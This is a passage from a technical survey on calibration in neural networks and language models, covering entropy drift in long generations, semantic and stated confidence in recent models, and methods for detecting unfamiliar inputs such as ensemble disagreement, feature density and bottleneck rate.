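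The proof is short. If the classifier is calibrated, label 1 has frequency $v$ among the inputs with output $v$, so outputting $v$ for them minimizes a proper loss. If it is not calibrated, replacing each output with the actual frequency of label 1 among the inputs that receive it lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the largest possible reduction is the calibration error in the decomposition above.

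So a classifier can be far from the best possible loss and still be calibrated, as long as relabelling its outputs would not improve it. Logistic regression often fails this condition. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common labels, in which inputs with label 0 are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and inputs with label 1 from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of label 1 is always 0.5. Logistic regression must fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its output rises steadily across this range, and it is severely miscalibrated even at its lowest loss.

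Deep networks have more freedom, since an extra layer or two can carry out a simple post-processing. They can't represent every jump, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for smooth adjustments. For squared error,

$$\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \text{largest reduction in loss} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a smooth measure of calibration error that needs no bins. If no smooth adjustment can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01.

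All of this concerns the expected loss on new data. The image classifiers of 2017 made many passes over small training sets, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Models trained on massive datasets have nearly the same loss on training data and new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as a plausible intuition rather than a theorem, that training is then likely to find any easy improvement.

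The condition also applies to bottleneck training. Adjusting the decoder's output doesn't change the representation, so it doesn't affect a compression penalty. If the decoder is flexible enough, minimizing expected cross-entropy plus such a penalty therefore also gives calibrated probabilities, although compression makes them less refined. As before, calibration is guaranteed only for the minimum of the expected loss, not the training loss.

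### Drift in generated text

A language model trained on next-token prediction can be well calibrated one token at a time and still go wrong over a long text. Scheibner and colleagues compared the loss with the entropy of the model's predictions, using human text as the context for both. But when a model generates text, its own earlier tokens become the context.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the entropy of a language model's predictions drifts upwards as it generates long texts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a loss of 3.17 nats per step on human text, but the entropy of its own long generations reached 4.11. Each slightly odd token makes the context less like the training data, which makes the next prediction more uncertain. Braverman and colleagues proved that even a very small average divergence per token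 between the model and real text can't rule out this drift over long texts.

They also proved that one parameter can fix it. The method raises the probability of every complete text to the same power, rescales the results to sum to one, and uses the power that gives the lowest loss. This is temperature scaling applied to whole texts, and it closes the gap between loss and entropy for the same reason as before. But rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute exactly. Lowering the temperature of each token separately is easy but doesn't have the same guarantee.

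Larger models have not removed the drift. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured it in four model families, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters. On Wikipedia passages and stories, large models drifted about as fast as small ones. On computer code, the drift shrank moderately with size. They argue that a model derails when it generates something it saw only once in training, and that more data barely reduces the chance of this for ordinary text because it has many more rare items than code.

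In practice, models write long coherent texts because engineers lower the temperature or train them further to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that both reduce the entropy but increase the loss on human text, so the output becomes steadier but less diverse. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy was too low. The researchers proved that a method could in principle correct the entropy without raising the loss if it predicted how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate token, but their own method takes too much computation to use.

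### Tokens and meanings

Someone who asks a language model a question usually cares about the answer and not its wording. The entropy of a generated text $S$ mixes the two. Since the text determines its meaning $M$,

$$H[S] = H[M] + H[S\mid M].$$

If a model always answers "Paris" but picks evenly among three phrasings, its token entropy, measured over the text, is 1.099 nats, and its semantic entropy, measured over meanings, is 0. If another model uses one phrasing but picks evenly among Paris, Rome and Berlin, both entropies are 1.099 nats, so only semantic entropy distinguishes the two models.

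In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether language models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same, using simple text matching for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct. The study ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, using model families that included Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

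Base models, which have had only next-token training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and some models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the post-processing argument to explain how this could happen when training never scored meanings directly. If a model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting probability away from them would lower its loss, and training should make this improvement if it is easy to learn. It is easy only if the model can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They proved parts of this argument and tested the rest by experiment.

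Further training often made calibration worse, usually by making models overconfident. In the clearest comparison, the base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained further with cross-entropy on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither training on such pairs nor reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers uses a proper scoring rule. If one of two answers is right with probability 0.9 and the model gives it with probability $q$, the expected reward is $0.1 + 0.8q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the model does best by always giving the likelier answer, just as absolute error favours stating a probability of 1.

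Chains of thought made base models underconfident on school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but it led by only a small margin because many individual chains reached wrong answers. A model that has to work out an answer can't predict it before starting, so the explanation for calibration no longer applies.

### Confidence in words

Most calibration measurements of the leading models of 2026 use a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Scale AI ranks models by accuracy but also reports a calibration error computed from this stated confidence. The stated number is generated text, not a token probability or a frequency over sampled answers, and ordinary next-token training does not score it against whether the model's own answer was right.

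In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), Sánchez gave six models the same 102 questions about values in charts. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3 | 97.8 |

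Gemini-3.1-Pro was clearly overconfident, and four of the others were somewhat underconfident. GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfect, but agreement between two averages doesn't establish calibration. On harder questions about financial documents, its accuracy was only 82.9%, or 78.9% when the relevant files were buried among others, and Sánchez found that the models' stated confidence did not fully reveal their wrong answers. (An audit found that some of the conclusions from the document task depend on how answers were graded.)

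Other comparisons also find large differences between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when filling gaps in proofs. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model there but had an ECE of 0.27. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and concludes that larger models are better calibrated. Brier scores alone can't show this, since they include refinement as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9, but 0.21 if it is right 70% of the time and always states 0.7.

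The most extreme overconfidence appeared on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only nine of the 87 (a fraction of 0.103) with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 every time.

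This result is evidence of poor calibration even though the model chose its own problems, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should come true 60% of the time however the problems were chosen. But some of the nine solutions shared a method, so the success rate is less certain than it would be with 87 independent trials.

The stated probabilities still helped distinguish successes from failures. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 0.75, compared with five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues therefore recommend using the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, not to predict how many will succeed. Post-processing could make the probabilities more realistic without changing their order, but the correction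 has to be estimated from problems of the same kind. The average stated probability would have to be divided by six for these conjectures, while GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence on the chart questions hardly needed correcting.

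## Can a network tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Checking or correcting a network's probabilities takes labelled examples of the kind it will meet in use. Sometimes it meets something else. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose categories are animals and vehicles, still outputs ten probabilities when someone gives it a photograph of a house number. Cross-entropy training doesn't determine what those probabilities should be, because the expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs:

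$$\sum_x p(x)\,H\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

An input with $p(x)=0$ contributes nothing to the expected loss. Suppose we add a fifth input, $e$, that never occurs in training to the toy problem. A network that outputs 0.9 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.1 for $c$ and $d$ has a loss of 0.325 whether it outputs 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01 for $e$. Its output for $e$ depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the course of training. Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and found that their softmax entropies on images of house numbers varied considerably between networks.

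### Disagreement between networks

This variation can be a signal that an input is unfamiliar. Networks that fit the training data well must give roughly the same predictions where there are data, but they can differ elsewhere. So we can train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and see where their predictions differ.

Let $\Theta$ be a network picked at random from those that training might produce. For a given input, let $q_\theta$ be one network's prediction, $\bar q$ the average prediction and $\hat Y$ a label drawn from the chosen network's prediction. The definition of mutual information then gives

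$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H(q_\theta)}_{\text{average softmax entropy}} + \underbrace{I[\hat Y;\Theta]}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

The disagreement term is also the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. Researchers commonly interpret the two terms on the right as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous or noisy labels, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

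Two inputs show why the split is useful. On input $u$, one network gives label 1 a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. On input $v$, both networks give label 1 a probability of 0.5.

| Input | Outputs | Predictive entropy | Average softmax entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| $v$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both $u$ and $v$, so they have the same predictive entropy. But a label for $u$ would be far more useful than one for $v$. If the label of $u$ is 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the first network from 0.5 to 0.99, and the predictive entropy for $u$ falls from 0.693 to 0.097. A label for $v$ would leave the weights and the entropy unchanged, because both networks assign it the same probability.

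### Why one network's entropy can mislead

A single network has no disagreement term, only its softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that if an ensemble's disagreement is a good guide to unfamiliarity, the softmax entropy of some of its members must be a bad one. Suppose the disagreement on input $x_1$ exceeds that on $x_2$ by more than $\delta$, while their predictive entropies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Average softmax entropy is predictive entropy minus disagreement, so

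$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\bigl(q_\theta(x_1)\bigr) \;<\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\bigl(q_\theta(x_2)\bigr) - (\delta-\varepsilon).$$

Averaged over the networks, the softmax entropy on $x_1$ is lower than on $x_2$ by more than $\delta-\varepsilon$, so the same must be true for at least one network. When $\delta$ is at least $\varepsilon$, that network ranks the less familiar input as the more certain one. Both networks in the table do this, each with an entropy of 0.056 on $u$ and 0.693 on $v$.

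The proposition guarantees only that at least one such network exists, and it requires similar predictive entropies. Softmax entropy may still separate unfamiliar inputs from clear, familiar ones, whose predictive entropy is low. But it can't separate $u$ from a familiar input for which both networks output 0.99, because their softmax entropy is 0.056 on each.

Image benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they contain few ambiguous pictures. When nearly all the familiar images are clear, high predictive entropy usually means an image is unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues use this to explain why predictive entropy often detects unfamiliar images better than disagreement does, even though predictive entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

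### The density of the representation

Ensembles are expensive, since five networks take five times the computation of one. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed getting both measurements from a single network. They train it with cross-entropy, run the training images through the encoder again, and fit one Gaussian to the representations of each class by computing their mean and covariance. The fitted density of a representation is

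$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,q(z\mid y).$$

A low density means that the input is unlike the training data and that the prediction can't be trusted. If the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates how ambiguous the label is. Adding an unfamiliar image to the training set raises the density around it, which is how a measure of missing data should behave. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the average density of test images rose as the training set grew.

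The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three other image collections. SVHN contains house numbers, while the other two contain everyday objects and are harder to tell from CIFAR-10.

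| Detector | Networks | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Density | 1 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Predictive entropy | 5 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Disagreement | 5 | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

On SVHN, density cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.6% to 2.1%, and one network does as well as five.

Results were much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories, chosen because a classifier was confident about them. With a ResNet50, softmax entropy scored 50.7, no better than guessing, and density scored 59.4, which means it ordered about two pairs in five wrongly. The disagreement among three networks scored 55.5.

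Density was also useful for active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. Starting from 20 labelled digits, a network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels when the program chose images by density, and with 245 when it chose them by softmax entropy. The gap widened when ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by 60 to 1. Choosing by density led to 70% accuracy with 240 labels, whereas accuracy with softmax entropy peaked at about 50%. With softmax entropy, the program kept choosing digits that people can't classify either, and a network learns little from labels for those.

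### Feature collapse

Density estimates depend on the encoder. If it maps a house number and a truck to the same representation, any density model will give them the same density. This failure is called feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues observed it in VGG-16, an older architecture. When VGG-16 was trained on handwritten digits, its densities for pictures of clothes overlapped with those for digits. On ImageNet-O, VGG-16's density scored 51.7, while the disagreement among three VGG-16 networks scored 56.6.

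They try to prevent collapse by keeping distances in the representation roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper one stops the encoder from overreacting to small changes. Two design choices encourage this. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x+g(x)$, and spectral normalisation limits how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by a factor of at most $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

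$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert .$$

The guarantee covers one such layer, not the whole network. A representation with fewer dimensions than the input can't keep every pair of inputs apart, and the training data only partly determine which differences the encoder loses. Mukhoti and colleagues also note that residual connections may account for much of the benefit even without spectral normalisation.

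### Can one model do both jobs?

The fitted Gaussians also imply label probabilities, $q(y\mid z) = q(y)\,q(z\mid y)/q(z)$, so it may seem wasteful to keep the softmax layer as well. Mukhoti and colleagues keep it because of what they call objective mismatch. The log loss of a mixture model on labels and representations together splits in two:

$$H_\theta[Y,Z] = H_\theta[Y\mid Z] + H_\theta[Z].$$

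Good label probabilities require the first term on the right to be low, and a good density requires the second to be low. Parameters that minimise both terms also minimise their sum, but parameters that minimise the sum may minimise neither term. In that case, any small change to the parameters that improves one term worsens the other at the same rate.

In a two-dimensional example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted three Gaussians in each of the three ways.

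| Quantity minimised | $H_\theta[Y\mid Z]$ | $H_\theta[Y,Z]$ | $H_\theta[Z]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_\theta[Y\mid Z]$ | 0.179 | 5.492 | 5.300 |
| $H_\theta[Y,Z]$ | 0.217 | 4.974 | 4.758 |
| $H_\theta[Z]$ | n/a | n/a | 4.707 |

By the identity, the joint value in the first row should be 5.479, but the error is too small to matter. Each fit is best on its own measure. The third fit has no label scores, because its Gaussians needn't correspond to classes. The Gaussians have to overlap widely to represent uncertainty about labels, but then they describe only loosely where the points are. Fitting them tightly improves the density but makes the label probabilities overconfident near mislabelled points.

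The mismatch comes from using a restricted model. If the classes form well-separated Gaussian clusters, or if the model is flexible enough to match the joint distribution exactly, one fit can be optimal for all three. Noisy labels make such well-separated clusters unlikely in practice.

Mukhoti and colleagues also assume that a softmax layer is well calibrated when it maximises the conditional likelihood, or equivalently minimises cross-entropy. As the previous section showed, a softmax layer can be miscalibrated even at its lowest loss.

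In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the softmax layer had an expected calibration error of 2.29%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.85%, so likelihood training alone had not calibrated the layer. The mixture's calibration error was 4.13%. Since 4.14% of its predictions were wrong, it probably gave nearly every image a confidence close to 1. The experiment therefore supports using the softmax layer rather than the mixture for label probabilities, but not assuming that likelihood training makes those probabilities accurate.

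### The rate as a detector

A variational bottleneck already includes a density model, the distribution $r(z)$ in its training penalty, the rate. If the noise is the same for every input, an input's rate is the average of $-\log r(z)$ over its noisy representations $z$, minus a constant. The rate then ranks inputs much as a feature density would. The main difference is that training the bottleneck also moves the representations towards $r$, while Mukhoti and colleagues fit their density after training the network.

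*Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) tested the rate on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The representation had only three dimensions, and $r$ was a mixture of 200 Gaussians. The table gives AUROC scores for telling the clothes from other images.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Same, temperature-scaled | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
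|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.2 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| Random noise | 87.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 66.0 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Clothes upside down | 85.6 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |

The rate beat the ordinary network's unscaled entropy every time, but temperature scaling beat the rate on noise and upside-down clothes. The temperature here was 100, far too high for calibration. Dividing ten logits by such a large $T$ makes every probability close to 0.1, and the entropy is then approximately

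$$\ln 10 - \frac{v}{2T^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the ten logits. Ranking images by this entropy amounts to ranking them by how little their logits vary. Much of the information about unfamiliarity was therefore already in the ordinary network's logits.

The rate was worse than entropy at finding the network's own mistakes on clothes, scoring 84.7 against 91.2 for the same network's entropy and 91.3 for the ordinary network's. Unusual inputs and difficult ones are often different images, so catching both requires both scores. One handbag had a high rate because of its long handle, but the network classified it confidently and correctly. Other pictures had low rates because they showed typical clothes, yet the network split its prediction between two categories.

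Alemi and colleagues also found that the bottleneck network was better calibrated than the ordinary one, which was overconfident. Their evidence is a plot of accuracy against confidence for this one dataset. The improvement may come from averaging rather than compression, because the bottleneck network averages its predictions over samples of $Z$, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

The rate did much worse in a later test. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN. The plain variational bottleneck scored 71.5, with large differences between runs, while an ordinary network scored 95.6. The paper's new method scored 98.6. It replaces $r$ with a codebook, a small set of distributions that summarise the training images. Each image belongs mostly to the distributions nearest to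 its $p(z\mid x)$, and its uncertainty score is its average divergence from them. With a single distribution in the codebook, the method reduces to the ordinary variational bottleneck.

They warn that some of the methods they tested are not directly comparable. But the plain bottleneck and the codebook version used the same base network, eight-dimensional representations and ten component distributions, so how the model describes its training data matters. On ImageNet-O the codebook version scored 74.3, against 64.2 for an ensemble of five networks. These figures shouldn't be compared with those of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose three-network ensembles scored between 51 and 58.

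### Can compression erase the signs of novelty?

The bottleneck rewards an encoder for dropping differences that don't help predict the label. Those differences often include the ones that mark an input as unfamiliar. An encoder that ignores colour because colour doesn't distinguish shirts from coats may also ignore the colour of something that isn't clothing. If the encoder gives a new input the same distribution of representations as a familiar one, density, rate and softmax entropy are the same for both.

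In the toy problem, clean merging uses two values of $Z$. If these are the only values the encoder can output, the new input $e$ must get one of them. Each value has probability 1/2, so every input, familiar or not, has a surprise of 0.693, and detection is impossible. A representation that keeps the four inputs apart could in principle have a fifth value that never occurs in training, and assigning it to $e$ would show that $e$ is unfamiliar.

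But compression doesn't have to remove the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. The penalty is averaged over the same inputs as the loss, so the exact objective doesn't depend on what happens to $e$ either. If all the training pictures are grey, an encoder that would respond to colour preserves no more information about them than one that wouldn't. Colour is more likely to be lost if it varies during training, because the encoder then reduces the penalty by discarding it and will probably discard new colours too.

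Even with only three dimensions, the representation kept some signs that the flipped clothes were unfamiliar. Shoes in FashionMNIST nearly always point left, and their rates rose markedly when Alemi and colleagues flipped them left to right. Most other clothes look much the same when flipped, which helps explain the low overall score of 68.7.

Contrary to the worry above, Apostolopoulou and colleagues argue that bottleneck methods avoid feature collapse by encouraging informative representations. Their codebook results show that a narrow representation can support good detection, but not that compression helps, because the codebook changes both the density model and the training procedure.

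Distance preservation conflicts with compression, because the lower limit $K_L$ requires the encoder to keep $a$ and $b$ apart, while the bottleneck objective favors merging them. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a designer could compute the density from an earlier, less compressed layer and use the compressed representation for classification.

### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

Disagreement has also been criticized as a measure. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, which isn't the same as ignorance. Three states of belief about the probability of label 1 illustrate the difference.

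| Belief | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally plausible | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally plausible | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

People often use the first belief to represent knowing nothing. The second includes the substantial knowledge that the input determines the label, yet its disagreement is more than three times as large. Wimmer and colleagues think that a measure of ignorance should be highest for the first. They also object that shifting a belief can change its disagreement. Moving an even spread from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 leaves its width unchanged but raises the disagreement. (They give the values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the integrals come to 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is small.)

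Their more practical objection is that the other term, the average softmax entropy, is only the learner's current estimate of the label uncertainty and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. With more data, the estimate should approach a constant. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the training data from 1% to 100% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the estimate started high and fell in three cases out of four. In those cases, part of the uncertainty that the formula treats as irreducible came from a lack of data. Mukhoti and colleagues had found the softmax entropy roughly constant on their digits, so the problem doesn't always appear.

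The split between the two terms also depended on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With an ensemble, both terms rose. With a Laplace approximation, which draws networks from a Gaussian around one trained network, almost all of the increase was in disagreement.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use these two words for too many different quantities. Epistemic uncertainty, for example, can mean disagreement, variance or feature density. The paper defines reducible uncertainty as how much predictive entropy would be expected to fall if the learner had unlimited further data. This depends on which data the learner collects and how it learns from them, and disagreement only estimates it.

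The estimate is an average over everything the learner considers possible, so it is right on average if the belief is right, but it can be badly wrong for a particular input. For example, the first belief in the table has a disagreement of 0.193, but unlimited data would remove all 0.693 nats if the label is in fact always 1, and none if label 1 has probability 0.5.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of input features. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that adding a feature can reduce it. In the toy problem, if the same annotators always dissent, including the annotator's name in $X$ would make the labels predictable. The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 that question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate cleanly in high-capacity networks.

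### What the defenders reply

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) defends mutual information because it measures how far predictive uncertainty could fall with more data. This only requires training to respond to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. The defence answers the complaint about the second belief in the table, since one label would remove all the uncertainty there, while a learner with the first belief would need many labels. It doesn't answer the complaint that the estimates are poor when data are scarce.

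Disagreement nevertheless works well for choosing which data to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it did better than predictive entropy in active learning, even in experiments where predictive entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that disagreement tracks what the next label would reveal about the parameters, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time.

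A reply from July 2026 treats the dispute over definitions as a choice of loss. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, start from a reversed cross-entropy, in which the labels follow the model's predictions and the surprises come from the true distribution $p$. For one input,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H(q_\theta\,\|\,p) = D(\bar q\,\|\,p) + I[\hat Y;\Theta] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H(q_\theta).$$

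The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so the left side equals $H(\bar q\,\|\,p)$. This is $H(\bar q)$ plus a divergence, and $H(\bar q)$ splits into disagreement and average entropy as before. Other proper losses lead to other measures in the same way. Squared error gives the variance of the predictions. Shifting a belief without changing its width leaves this variance unchanged, so variance passes the test that mutual information failed. On this view, choosing a loss also determines the measure of uncertainty.

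The extra term, $D(\bar q\,\|\,p)$, is the error of the averaged prediction, and computing it requires the true distribution. Suppose every network gives label 1 a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.01. The disagreement is zero and the softmax entropy is 0.056 nats, but the extra term is 4.503 nats. An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. Alamri and colleagues quote Bickford Smith and colleagues on the need for "external grounding", which here means labels for the new kind of input.

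### Disagreement in large models

Larger networks may also disagree less even when they have no more information about the input. Kirsch shows how this can happen using ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all networks give label 1 a probability of 0.99 on input $u$ and the other half give it 0.01. If we group them at random and treat each group's average as one prediction, the disagreement between groups is 0.637 for groups of one, 0.319 for groups of two and 0.142 for groups of four, and it approaches zero as the groups grow. The overall prediction stays at 0.5, and grouping adds no information about $u$. The networks within each group still disagree, but comparing the groups' averages doesn't measure that disagreement.

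Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because it averages over many internal units. In experiments on MNIST, disagreement between networks fell as they became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for telling digits from clothes still rose slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lower scores don't necessarily reduce it. However, a threshold chosen on small networks could fail on large ones, because their scores are lower.

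On CIFAR-10, the score for detecting SVHN slowly declined as Kirsch divided 24 networks into larger and larger groups. The decline was modest, but Kirsch notes that a difference of that size can separate the best methods from simple baselines.

Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by learning ten masks for one wide network trained on MNIST. Each mask selected part of the network's weights, giving ten smaller networks that fitted the training data but differed from one another as much as possible. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothes than the original network's softmax entropy. Similar experiments on ImageNet classifiers had mixed results, and Kirsch says they don't prove that averaging inside wide networks causes the collapse.
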